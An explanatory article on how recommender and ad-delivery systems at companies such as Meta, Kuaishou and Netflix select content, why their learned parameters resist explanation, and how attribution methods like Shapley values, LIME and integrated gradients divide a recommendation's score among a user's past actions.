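# Explaining recommender and ad-serving systems, and the limits of explaining software that programmed itself

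## How does a recommender or ad system decide what to show, and in what sense did it program itself?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for a particular person. The large platforms use a similar system for advertising, which picks the ads each person sees and sets what the advertiser pays. One of these systems selected most of what people see online. Engineers wrote a model with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure set those numbers from records of what people had clicked, watched and skipped, so no engineer wrote the rule that puts one song ahead of another for a particular listener.

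Will Knight, then the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, raised public concern about this arrangement in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017). The line under the headline read, "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." The article opened with an experimental self-driving car from the chip maker Nvidia, but Knight also wrote that the computers that serve ads and recommend songs had programmed themselves. That claim is about where the rules came from, and it is separate from the claim that nobody knows what the rules are. Following a single request through such a system shows exactly what the claim about origins means, and that it is much narrower than it sounds.

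### One feed request

One example is Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to find something new. When someone opens it, the servers fetch that person's history of posts liked, saved and shared, authors visited, and seconds spent watching. The system then chooses from a pool of posts that Meta (2023), Instagram's owner, counts in the billions. A good model is far too slow to score billions of posts while a person waits, so models that need little computation narrow the pool first, and models that need more computation rank what remains. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public page last updated in June 2026, gives the current figures. Retrieval, the stage that cuts the pool to a short list, returns up to 1,500 posts. An early ranking stage keeps the best 100, and a late ranking stage puts them in order.

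Retrieval draws on several sources. Some are crude, such as a list of trending posts. Others find posts similar to ones the person has already engaged with, or posts by the same authors. The most important source here is a two-tower model, a pair of neural networks (layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers). One network takes in facts about the user and the other facts about the post, and each produces an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents that user or post.

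The system scores an item by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results. If the user's embedding is (1, 2) and the item's is (3, 1), the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. An item at (0, 2) would score 4 and rank lower. Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody assigns a meaning, such as "golf", to any position in them.

This design is fast because the post's network takes no input about the user. Meta can therefore compute the posts' embeddings in advance, once a day, and store them in an index built for finding near neighbours. Only the user's embedding has to be computed at request time. But the model cannot use facts about the user and post as a pair, such as how often this person has watched this author, and Meta says such facts are usually the most powerful ones available.

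They come in at late ranking, where a heavier network estimates a whole set of engagement probabilities for each post: the chance that this person will click it, like it, save it, or ask to see less of its kind. Meta then folds the estimates into one number with a short formula, which adds up the welcome actions and subtracts the unwelcome ones:

Value of a post = a × p(click) + b × p(like) − c × p(see less), and so on for other actions

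Each p is a model's estimate, and the weights a, b and c set how much the platform values each action. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for a click, 3 for a like and 10 for "see less". Post A has probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.005, so it scores 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.40. Post B has probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002, so it scores 0.48 and goes first. If the platform lowers the weight on likes from 3 to 1, post A scores 0.30 and post B scores 0.28, so post A goes first even though the model's estimates haven't changed.

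After sorting the posts by this number, the system finally removes or demotes those that other models have flagged as potentially harmful. It also applies simple business rules, such as not showing two posts by the same author in a row.

Similar systems outside Explore decide which comments appear under a post and which notifications count as important, and Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram runs more than one thousand models. Other platforms have begun to combine the stages of the funnel in a single network. A generative recommender produces the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces the next word. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), such models mostly retrieve candidates for a separate ranker, though in a few systems their first outputs go straight to the user. At the streaming service Yandex Music, one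 network replaced more than 15 retrieval sources and two ranking stages, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports 1.41% more active users in the live experiment. That network still generates candidates and then ranks them.

### One ad request

An ad request goes through the same funnel, but an advertiser is also involved. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) divides the process into two stages. First, the advertiser creates the ad by choosing its text and images, its goal (such as website visits), its budget, and the kinds of people who may see it, a choice called targeting. Then, in the delivery stage, the platform chooses which of the targeted people actually see the ad. An advertiser can therefore explain the targeting fully and honestly and still not know why the ad reached the people it did.

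When a slot for an ad comes up on someone's screen, the system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person. At Meta the retrieval stage cuts tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand, by Meta's (2024) account. Larger models then score what is left. The one that Meta (2026) described for Instagram has on the order of a trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, and has to answer in roughly a tenth of a second. The survivors meet in an auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

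Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is another engagement probability, the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. Multiplying the bid by this rate converts a price per sale into the value of showing the ad once. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 for a sale, the model puts the chance of a sale at 1 in 100, and the quality term is 0.02. The showing is worth $0.10, and adding the quality term gives a total of 0.12. A rival bids only $4, but its chance of a sale is 4 in 100 and its quality term is 0.01, so its total is 0.17 and it wins the slot. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, 2023) describes the same auction as a money value for the showing plus a quality bid.

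Google's search ads work in a similar way. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the bid and measures of quality at the time of the auction, including the expected clickthrough rate and users' experience of the page the ad links to. Google recalculates Ad Rank for every search and for different positions on the results page.

The formula is simple arithmetic, but in practice machine learning produces every term in it, including the bid. Most advertisers on Meta set a budget, and the platform then bids for them, person by person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta does not tell the advertiser those bids or the cost of reaching each person.

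### Training

The numbers (1, 2) and (3, 1) typically start out random. The platform logs each item it shows a user and what the user then did. During training, the system goes through the log and, for each entry, predicts the user's action, measures how far the prediction was from what happened, and shifts every parameter involved a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

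The small example can illustrate one such step. The logistic function, a standard curve, turns the score of 5 into a 99.3% predicted probability of a click. If the log records that the user scrolled past, the error is 0.993. The usual rule moves the user's numbers away from the item's, and the item's away from the user's, in proportion to that error. With a step size of 0.1, the user goes from (1, 2) to about (0.70, 1.90) and the item from (3, 1) to about (2.90, 0.80). The new score is 3.56, which gives a probability of 97.2%. The prediction is still badly wrong, but less so, and the next event in the log will change the numbers again. No person chose the value 0.70, which the rule calculated from the starting numbers and one missed click.

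The same cycle sets the parameters in the heavy ranking networks, and it continues after the system goes live. In 2023 Meta could retrain the Explore rankers every hour on fresh data. Meta's engineers use two measures to check whether the predictions are accurate. Calibration divides the predicted click rate by the actual one, so 1 is perfect and 1.2 means the model predicts 20% more clicks than actually occur. Normalised entropy divides the model's average error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the overall click rate. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the model does no better than the baseline. A model can do well on both measures even if nobody knows how it arrives at any of its predictions.

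### What people write and what training writes

Training sets the model's parameters, while people write the architecture, the training objective, the data pipeline, and the filters and business rules applied at the end. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how long the embeddings are, and whether the model can combine user and item information before the final score. The objective specifies which actions the model should predict and how to count an error. The pipeline determines what gets logged and in what form the model receives it.

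"Programmed itself" can therefore mean that an optimisation procedure, which people designed and ran on records of behaviour, set the numbers that determine which history leads to which prediction. The computer did not choose its own goal or write its own source code. But a user who asks why they were shown golf and not cooking is asking about the part that training produced. The architecture and objective are the same for golfers and cooks, so the difference comes from the parameters and the histories those parameters act on.

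Engineers' choices and automated ones are not completely separate. Even the weights in the value formula, which seem the most human part of the system because they state the platform's goals, are tuned partly by automated search at Meta, which describes hundreds of such settings. Engineers name the metric to raise and the metrics that must not fall, and the search tries out combinations on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. In Explore, the early ranker learns to imitate another learned model, the heavier late ranker, by predicting whether it would put a post among its top results.

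Learned parameters can even carry out a legal duty. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to make the audience that sees such an ad more similar, in gender and estimated race, to the audience eligible to see it. For example, among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a gender gap of no more than 10%. Timmaraju and colleagues trained a controller to decide when to raise an ad's bid for a given viewer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that bring the desired result. The controller learned through training how to pursue the targets that lawyers and engineers had written.

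The hand-written share of these systems has also shrunk since Knight's 2017 article, so his phrase fits the systems of 2026 better. Meta presented its 2024 retrieval system as a move away from rule-based logic and hand-designed input signals. X, formerly Twitter, stated in the notes to its published feed code that it had removed every hand-engineered feature.

### Explanations, and who wants them

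An explanation of such a system can fail in two ways. Researchers call it unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model computed, and implausible if people don't find it convincing. Suppose a video is labeled "Because you like golf." Most golfers would find that plausible, but if someone removes all golf from the viewer's history, reruns the model, and gets the same score for the video, the label is unfaithful.

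An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Meta lists "How many posts have been processed in one batch" among the signals behind its estimate of whether a person will click "not interested". Hardly anyone would give that as a reason for disliking a post, but the model may well use it. Plausibility is easy to test by asking people, but testing faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model itself, which a reader who has only the explanation cannot do.

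Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover a single output, such as why a post came first for one person this morning, while others cover a whole model, such as what tends to raise a post's ranking. An explanation of one kind can be poor evidence for the other, because a signal that matters a lot on average may have played no part in a particular case. Either kind can also describe outputs accurately without explaining the mechanism, the internal steps that turn inputs into outputs.

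Whether an explanation is useful depends on who is asking for it. A user mostly wants to know why an item appeared and how to get more or less of the same. For that audience, Meta published the ten most important prediction models behind a feed rather than everything, reasoning that too much technical detail can make a system harder to understand. That choice is defensible, but it sacrifices completeness for readability.

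Advertisers and creators, whose income is at stake, want to know why an ad or a video reached so few people, or the wrong ones, and what it would cost to change that. Engineers have the code and the parameters, but they often need more basic information. Meta acknowledges that before Instagram had a central register of its models, an on-call engineer dealing with a malfunctioning model had to ask its owners what it was for and how important it was.

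Auditors need to establish whether the system treats people lawfully, and they cannot just take the company's word for it. Under the housing settlement, an outside firm checks Meta's compliance every four months. According to Imana and colleagues, the firm recomputes the gaps from aggregate counts that Meta supplies and compares them with the targets. It has no privileged access to Meta's internal data, receives no cost figures, and runs no test ads. Imana and colleagues bought ads as ordinary customers and ran the same ad in pairs, with and without the bid adjustment. They found that the adjustment narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person. The outside firm could not have detected that increase from the data it receives.

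## Why are recommender and ad systems hard to explain?

If Meta had shared more data, the outside firm that checks its housing ads could have seen what the bid adjustment cost. But even with access to every file, the firm could not have looked up why the model expected one person to click an ad and another to ignore it. Some obstacles to explaining these systems affect any large neural network, while others are specific to software that matches people with items.

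### Embedding dimensions have no fixed meaning

A score of 5 is hard to explain from the two embeddings because their individual positions may not stand for anything recognizable. If the first position meant "golf", the item at (3, 1) would be mostly about golf. But training adjusts the embeddings only to get the dot products right, and many different lists of numbers give the same dot products.

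Put all the users' embeddings in the rows of a matrix P and all the items' embeddings in the rows of a matrix Q. The table of every user's score for every item is then PQᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Multiply P by M, and Q by the transpose of M⁻¹. The new scores are:

(PM)(Q(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = PMM⁻¹Qᵀ = PQᵀ

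Every score stays the same, although every number in the embeddings may have changed. For example, M could double the users' first position and halve their second, and do the reverse for items. The user at (1, 2) moves to (2, 1), the item at (3, 1) moves to (1.5, 2), and the score is still 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5. M could also rotate the embeddings, which mixes the positions. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the user is at about (2.12, 0.71) and the item at (2.83, −1.41). The two positions now contribute 6 and −1 to the score instead of 3 and 2, so the second position seems to count against the item.

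Engineers often compare whole embeddings instead, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists. It is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rescaling changes this measure too, even though it would be a natural basis for a label such as "similar to a video you watched". In the first example, the cosine between user and item rises from 0.71 to 0.89. The other item from the earlier example moves from (0, 2) to (0, 4), and its cosine with the user falls from 0.89 to 0.45. Rescaling therefore reverses which item is the better match by cosine, although the model scores the first item higher both times, by 5 to 4. The cosine between the two items rises from 0.32 to 0.80.

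*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows when this happens in matrix factorisation, the simplest kind of embedding model. It depends on regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that keeps a model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices, rescaling doesn't affect it, so training doesn't favour any one version and the cosines are arbitrary. One permitted rescaling gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, it changes with rescaling. In the example, the squares of the user's and item's numbers add up to 15 before the rescaling and 11.25 after, so for that pair alone training would favour the second version. With this kind of penalty, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change the cosines.

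Steck and colleagues leave open whether a unique cosine is a good measure of similarity. They cite earlier work in which the penalty on the product gave better predictions on new data, so a developer who picks the more accurate model may end up with the arbitrary cosines. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they did not test any.

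*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective. If a suitable objective keeps every embedding at length 1, rescaling is no longer possible and the cosine is well defined. That fixes similarity between whole embeddings, but it doesn't give the individual positions a meaning, because a rotation can still mix the positions while keeping every length at 1.

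In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), two engineers at Netflix, measured how much a recommender's embeddings changed between versions two weeks apart. On average, a user's new embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.013 with their old one, about what two unrelated lists of numbers would give. They then aligned the new embeddings with the old ones using a transformation that left every score unchanged, and the similarity rose to 0.82. Most of the apparent change was therefore in the coordinates, not in what the model had learned about people. The alignment keeps each position's role steady between versions, which helps other programs that use the embeddings, but someone would still have to find out what that role is.

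Like other neural networks, recommenders have internal numbers without fixed meanings, but many of their inputs are also bare ID numbers, which reveal nothing about the videos they label. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a language model's fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 pieces of text with a large recommender's continuously changing set of billions of IDs. An ID may not even have its own embedding, because several IDs share a row when the embedding table is too small. Meta also lets different kinds of input share one table to save memory.

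### The evidence is other people's behaviour

A golf video's embedding depends on everyone who watched or skipped it. In the training example, one person's missed click moved an item from (3, 1) to (2.90, 0.80), which changes the item's score for the next person. A complete answer to "why was I shown this?" would therefore include what strangers did. The platform cannot show those records without exposing the strangers. It can say "people like you watched this", but that leaves out who those people are and how they resemble the user.

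Systems that analyse the content itself also depend on audience behaviour. OneRec, a generative recommender built for the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, represents each video by three codes, from coarse to fine. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the codes are based on the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames. Training then makes the representations of videos more similar if they tend to attract the same people. Two videos on different subjects can therefore end up with similar codes because they share an audience.

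Even without the privacy restriction, a recommendation could not be traced to a short list of records. One OneRec model, with just under a billion parameters, took about 100 billion training examples to converge, and each batch of examples changed the parameters slightly. Recommenders also use other people's behaviour to describe the items themselves. A bank's credit model learns from other customers too, but its inputs, such as income and debt, have meaning without those customers' data.

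### Size

Older industrial recommenders took in thousands of inputs, many of which engineers had built by hand and named, such as a person's past click rate on posts about a given topic. Zhai and colleagues at Meta replaced these inputs with a single time-ordered sequence of the person's actions and slower-changing facts such as language. They relied on a network with 1.5 trillion parameters to learn whatever the hand-built inputs had measured. In live tests, the network improved the company's metrics by 12.4%.

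*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which serves billions of people. It takes 16,000 past actions as input and has 18 layers of attention, an operation that weighs the entries of a sequence against one another. The actions form about 128 million pairs, most of which the model skips to save time. But each layer works on the output of the one before, so the later layers compare mixtures of many actions rather than individual ones.

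Meta's main advertising model, GEM, is of a similar size. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), it has trillions of embedding parameters, billions of other parameters, and activity histories that can run to tens of thousands of entries. The trillions somewhat overstate the difficulty, because most of those parameters are in lookup tables, and one request uses only the rows for its own user, history and candidate ads. The billions of parameters that combine those rows are harder to understand. Even the much smaller version of OneRec described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) went live with a billion parameters, which is still far too many for anyone to inspect.

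Replacing hand-built inputs with raw histories makes recommendations easier to explain in some ways and harder in others. A user can recognise "You watched this video on Tuesday" more easily than a weighted counter. But the old counters gave engineers terms for explaining a recommendation, such as "high click rate on golf", and in the new models any equivalent is spread across unnamed numbers. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same change in advertising, where the model now learns combinations of inputs that engineers used to specify.

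Recommenders also have to compress long histories, which can make a simple reason inaccurate. OneRec can draw on up to 100,000 videos from one person's history. It groups similar videos, replaces each one with the video nearest the centre of its group, and uses the group's average play time and date. It then reduces 2,000 of these entries to 128 lists of numbers. If a label read "because you watched this video", the video might represent a dozen others, with an average play time that matches none of them.

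Checking such a label also takes a lot of computation. *SOLAR* (2026) describes another Kuaishou model, which handles 12,000 past actions and 3,000 candidate videos per request, usually within 19 milliseconds. Testing each past action by deleting it and rerunning the model would take 12,000 more runs. Run one after another at 19 milliseconds each, they would take nearly four minutes and still miss any effect that appears only when two actions are deleted together.

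Language models are just as large as recommenders, but a person can read the text that goes into a language model, while few people could read through 16,000 of their own clicks and remember what each was about. The problem will probably grow, because Meta finds that its ad predictions keep improving as it adds computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

### Several models in sequence

Even a complete explanation of Explore's late ranking stage would cover only the order of about 100 posts. If a user's feed has no cooking videos, the reason may be that retrieval picked none from the billions available, so the late ranker never scored one.

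Meta's ad system has more of these handovers. One model condenses a person's long history into an embedding and stores it ahead of time, without any information about the ads. A second model combines that embedding with recent activity and the details of each ad to score the ad. Someone tracing a score back through the second model therefore reaches the embedding, a list of numbers with no fixed meanings, and has to start tracing again in the first model.

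Meta (2025) explains that GEM passes on what it learns to hundreds of models that serve users directly. One method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. During this training, an extra component corrects GEM's predictions using the latest real outcomes. The model that scores an ad may therefore have learned a pattern from GEM's estimates without being trained on the clicks behind it. For some ads, Meta also chooses which model handles a request based on the person's context, so two people's scores for the same ad can come from different models. Other companies also use many models. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025), a paper from LinkedIn, reports that ranking and recommendation systems "often incorporate thousands of predictive models".

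OneRec was an attempt to replace the sequence of retrieval and ranking stages with a single network. By June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. Explaining why a video wasn't shown no longer requires finding the stage that removed it. The older pipeline was hardly transparent, since hundreds of competing goals acted at different stages and engineers kept patching the conflicts between them.

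But OneRec also uses a neural network in place of one of the more readable parts of a recommender, the formula that adds up engagement probabilities with fixed weights. The network produces a personalised preference score, which serves as the reward when OneRec trains by reinforcement learning. People still set weights for the different actions while training the network, but engineers can no longer split a finished score into the amounts contributed by a like or a click, as they could with the old formula.

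### Constant change

The exact recommendation model that scored a post this morning may have existed for only a few minutes, and nobody can run it again unless the company saved the version of every part. In 2021, a new version of a Meta recommendation model took three to six hours to reach the machines that serve users. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports a delay of about one minute with the newest method. The engineers achieved this partly by no longer keeping each model consistent. They found that many recommenders predict just as well when some parts are newer than others, so a live model can run for half an hour on a mixture of old and new parameters. Some updates include only the most important 10% of the parameters.

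Experiments can also lead a system to treat similar people differently at the same moment. Kuaishou tested the SOLAR model on 6.14% of traffic, with another 6.14% as a control group, in an app with more than 400 million daily users. Two people with identical histories could have seen different videos because they were in different groups. The new model raised video views by 0.68%. *SOLAR* describes even a 0.12% gain as meaningful for the business, so companies have a reason to run many such tests. At Instagram, successful experiments and other changes lead to more than ten model launches a week, according to Meta.

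Recommenders also influence their own training data. OneRec first learned from videos that Kuaishou's older system had chosen to show. Its developers say that learning only from these would have kept it from doing better than the older system, so they added reinforcement learning. For the second version, they report larger gains when the training data included traffic from OneRec's own recommendations. They take this as a sign that the model fits real behaviour better, which may be right. But when a model learns from the results of earlier recommendations, a pattern such as "people who watch golf also watch cooking" can be true partly because an earlier model kept showing cooking videos to people who watch golf. An explanation could accurately describe the pattern the model used and still mislead readers about where it came from.

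Companies retrain many kinds of model, but few retrain them by the minute on data the models helped to produce. Some explanations still stay accurate longer than others. In the Netflix comparison, a user's aligned embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original after four weeks, so a broad statement about someone's tastes may hold for weeks even when nobody can reproduce the exact score behind one recommendation.

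### Rival bids and other users

Whether an ad appears can also depend on things unrelated to the person using the app. In the earlier auction, an ad with a total value of 0.17 beat one with 0.12. If the winner's budget had run out an hour before, the other ad would have taken the slot, even though the person and the model were the same. Who else is online matters too. If a shop has $50 to spend today and the platform finds plenty of likely buyers at noon, it may spend the whole budget on them. Someone who opens the app at nine in the evening then won't see the shop's ad that day, whatever is in their profile.

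An ad's content doesn't fully explain who sees it either. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Kuaishou, ads with identical content can reach very different audiences if their advertisers want different results, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Kuaishou's model generates a code for an ad, then predicts the revenue from showing it. Its training gives more weight to examples from users with a high long-term value to advertisers. The system also adjusts how widely it searches for ads according to how busy its servers are, so the same person could get a different ad at a busy time.

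This obstacle mostly affects advertising. A post's place in an ordinary feed also depends on the posts it competes with, but no one bids for the slot.

### Secrecy and technical opacity

An auditor with the code, the parameters and the complete logs could work out why an ad won its auction by comparing its total value with those of the rival ads in the log. The auditor could also look up the weights in the value formula, the experiment a user was in and the retrieval source that supplied a post. Users lack these facts because the company does not publish them. Some of that secrecy protects others, such as advertisers who don't want competitors to know their bids. But the complexity of neural networks is not a reasonable excuse for withholding an auction result.

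Privacy is a different kind of obstacle because it limits who can see the explanation. An auditor bound to confidentiality could inspect the behaviour of the strangers whose data shaped a recommendation, but the user who received it could not.

Sometimes the company itself lacks the facts, as Instagram's engineers did before they had a central register of models. Meta admits that declines in ranking quality also went unnoticed. This kind of opacity doesn't come from secrecy or from a fundamental limit on explaining the models. Once Instagram also had standard quality checks, teams found faults they had missed.

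An auditor with full access would still have to explain embeddings with no fixed meanings, many layers that mix thousands of past actions, and parameters that billions of examples had each changed a little. Zielnicki and Hsiao worked at the company that owned the model and had access to its embeddings, yet they still called the dimensions "arbitrary and uninterpretable". An auditor with a saved copy of the model could, however, change one input, run the model again and see whether the score changes, which an outsider usually cannot do.

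## Which inputs raised an item's score?

Attribution divides one output's score among the inputs. A recommender's inputs are mainly the person's past actions, so an attribution might give 0.3 to one film in their history and 0.1 to another. The simplest form of attribution is to delete one film from a saved history, rerun the model and see how much the score changes. Attribution treats the trained parameters as fixed, so it gives no share to the other people whose behaviour determined those parameters.

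There are several ways to divide a score, and they can disagree even when the model is simple enough to describe in a sentence.

### Three films

Suppose a person's history contains two films from one series, A and B, and an unrelated film, C. The model gives the next film in the series a score of 0.6 if the history includes A, B or both, since either one marks the person as a fan. C always adds 0.1. The next film therefore scores 0.7 with the full history and 0 with an empty one.

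Leave-one-out attribution deletes each film in turn and records how far the score falls. Without A, the score is still 0.7, because B alone has the same effect as A and B together. A gets 0, B gets 0 for the same reason, and C gets 0.1. The shares add up to only 0.1, so most of the score is not attributed to any film.

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for splitting a team's winnings, avoid that gap. The calculation starts from an empty history, adds the films one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each film adds. A comes before B in half of the six orders and adds 0.6. In the other half it comes after B and adds nothing. Its average is 0.3, B's is also 0.3, and C's is 0.1, which together make 0.7. The general formula is:

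φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of actions, and v(S) is the score when the history holds only the actions in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out action i, and |S| is the number of actions in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n actions in which exactly the actions in S come before i. For film A, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for {B} and {C}, and 1/3 for {B, C}. Adding A raises the score by 0.6 when S is empty or {C}, and doesn't change it when S contains B, so A's value is 0.6 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.3.

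Both answers are correct. A user can use leave-one-out to see how the score would change if they deleted this one film today. An engineer can use Shapley values to see how much each film accounts for, compared with an empty history, when interchangeable films share the credit. If a user sees a Shapley value of 0.3 beside film A and deletes the film, expecting the score to drop to 0.4, the score won't change. An engineer who sees two zeros from leave-one-out would be wrong to conclude that the series has no effect on the score.

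### SHAP and the meaning of "absent"

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that only one way of dividing a score among inputs meets three conditions (restated in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). First, the shares and the starting value must add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input must get a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

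The proof holds only after someone has fixed v by deciding how to score a history when some actions are "absent". One option is to erase the film. Another is to fill the gap at random from other users' histories and take the average score. If half of the other users have seen C, the second option lowers C's share in the example from 0.1 to 0.05, although the model is the same. This is because the user is now compared with a typical user, who already gets 0.05 from C on average.

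Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for real histories, because each extra action doubles the number of sets. Three films make 8 sets, and a hundred make more than 10³⁰. Software therefore estimates the values by sampling, regression or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews these methods.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one instead of dividing the score directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). For a recommender, the program makes many copies of a person's history, deletes random actions from them, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each action's coefficient in the formula is its attribution,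 which is roughly how much the action adds to the score, on average, across histories similar to the original.

Someone has to choose which histories count as "similar", and LIME's coefficients depend on that choice. If all eight possible histories in the three-film example count equally, the coefficients are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If only the full history and those missing a single film count, they are 0, 0 and 0.1. LIME can therefore give the Shapley values, the leave-one-out values or something in between. The fit to all eight histories also predicts 0.85 for the full history, where the model gives 0.7, because a linear formula cannot express that either of two films is enough. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

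### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP may need to run the model thousands of times. Neural networks allow a method that takes less computation, which is to use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one input number rises slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every past action.

The gradient alone fails in the same way as leave-one-out. Let a be 1 if the person has seen film A and 0 if not, and define b and c the same way for films B and C. Suppose the network computes 0.6 × (a + b − ab) + 0.1c, which reproduces every score in the example. The gradient for A is then 0.6 × (1 − b), which is 0 when B is in the history.

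Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline z, such as an empty history, and raises all the inputs together until they reach their real values x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(z + t(x − z)) / ∂xᵢ dt

A fraction t of the way along the path, the gradient for A is 0.6 × (1 − t), which averages 0.3 over the whole path. Integrated gradients therefore agrees with the Shapley values here, though it doesn't in general. It measures how much of the difference in score between the baseline person and this one comes from each action. The path passes through histories that no real user has, such as one containing "0.5 of film A". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples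 to the original claims that the method is unique and prove four replacements.

An empty history is an awkward baseline for a recommender because films the person has never watched stay at 0 all along the path and so get no share, even though a model may well learn something from a science fiction fan having skipped *Star Wars*. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) uses other users' histories as baselines instead. Its method, SPINRec, computes one attribution for each of about ten sampled users and keeps whichever does best on a test of faithfulness.

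### Attention weights

Many recommenders also produce attention weights, which are easy to mistake for an explanation of the score. Each past action gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it goes into the mixture passed to the next layer. A weight of 0.4 on film A means that 40% of that mixture came from A's numbers. It doesn't show whether the mixture raised or lowered the score. In later layers, the entries being weighted are already mixtures of many actions, so a weight there doesn't belong to a single action.

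In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could produce the same prediction. In the three-film example, if A and B have the same embedding, a model could put 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, or the reverse, and the mixture would be identical.

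Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to find alternative weights, and argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. That is a fair answer to the argument from alternative weights, but it doesn't establish that a large weight means a large influence, which someone has to test for each model.

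### How to test an attribution

The usual test is deletion. The tester removes the actions that the attribution ranks highest, reruns the model and watches the item's score or position. If the ranking is faithful, the item should fall faster than it does when the tester removes actions at random. In an insertion test, the tester starts with an empty history, adds the top-ranked actions and watches the score recover.

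Even with these tests, the choice of measure partly determines which method looks more faithful. In the three-film example, leave-one-out ranks C first. Deleting C lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.6, while deleting A, one of the two top films by Shapley value, changes nothing, so leave-one-out looks more faithful. If the tester deletes two films, the result reverses. Deleting Shapley's top two, A and B, lowers the score to 0.1, while deleting leave-one-out's top two, C and one film of the series, lowers it only to 0.6. Insertion also favours Shapley, because adding back A alone brings the score to 0.6, while adding back C alone brings it to 0.1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

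A more basic check is the randomisation test, in which the tester replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones and computes the attribution again. If the ranking of films hardly changes, it cannot reflect anything the model learned. A label that picks whichever watched film shares the most genres with the recommendation would fail, even if users found it convincing. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an attribution can depend on the parameters and still be wrong.

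### Results on recommenders

Barkan, Bogina and colleagues (2024), in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*, adapted deletion and insertion tests to user histories. They also introduced LXR, a second network that learns to rate a user's past actions by how much removing them lowers the recommended item's score. Once trained, LXR can explain a new recommendation without another round of deletions.

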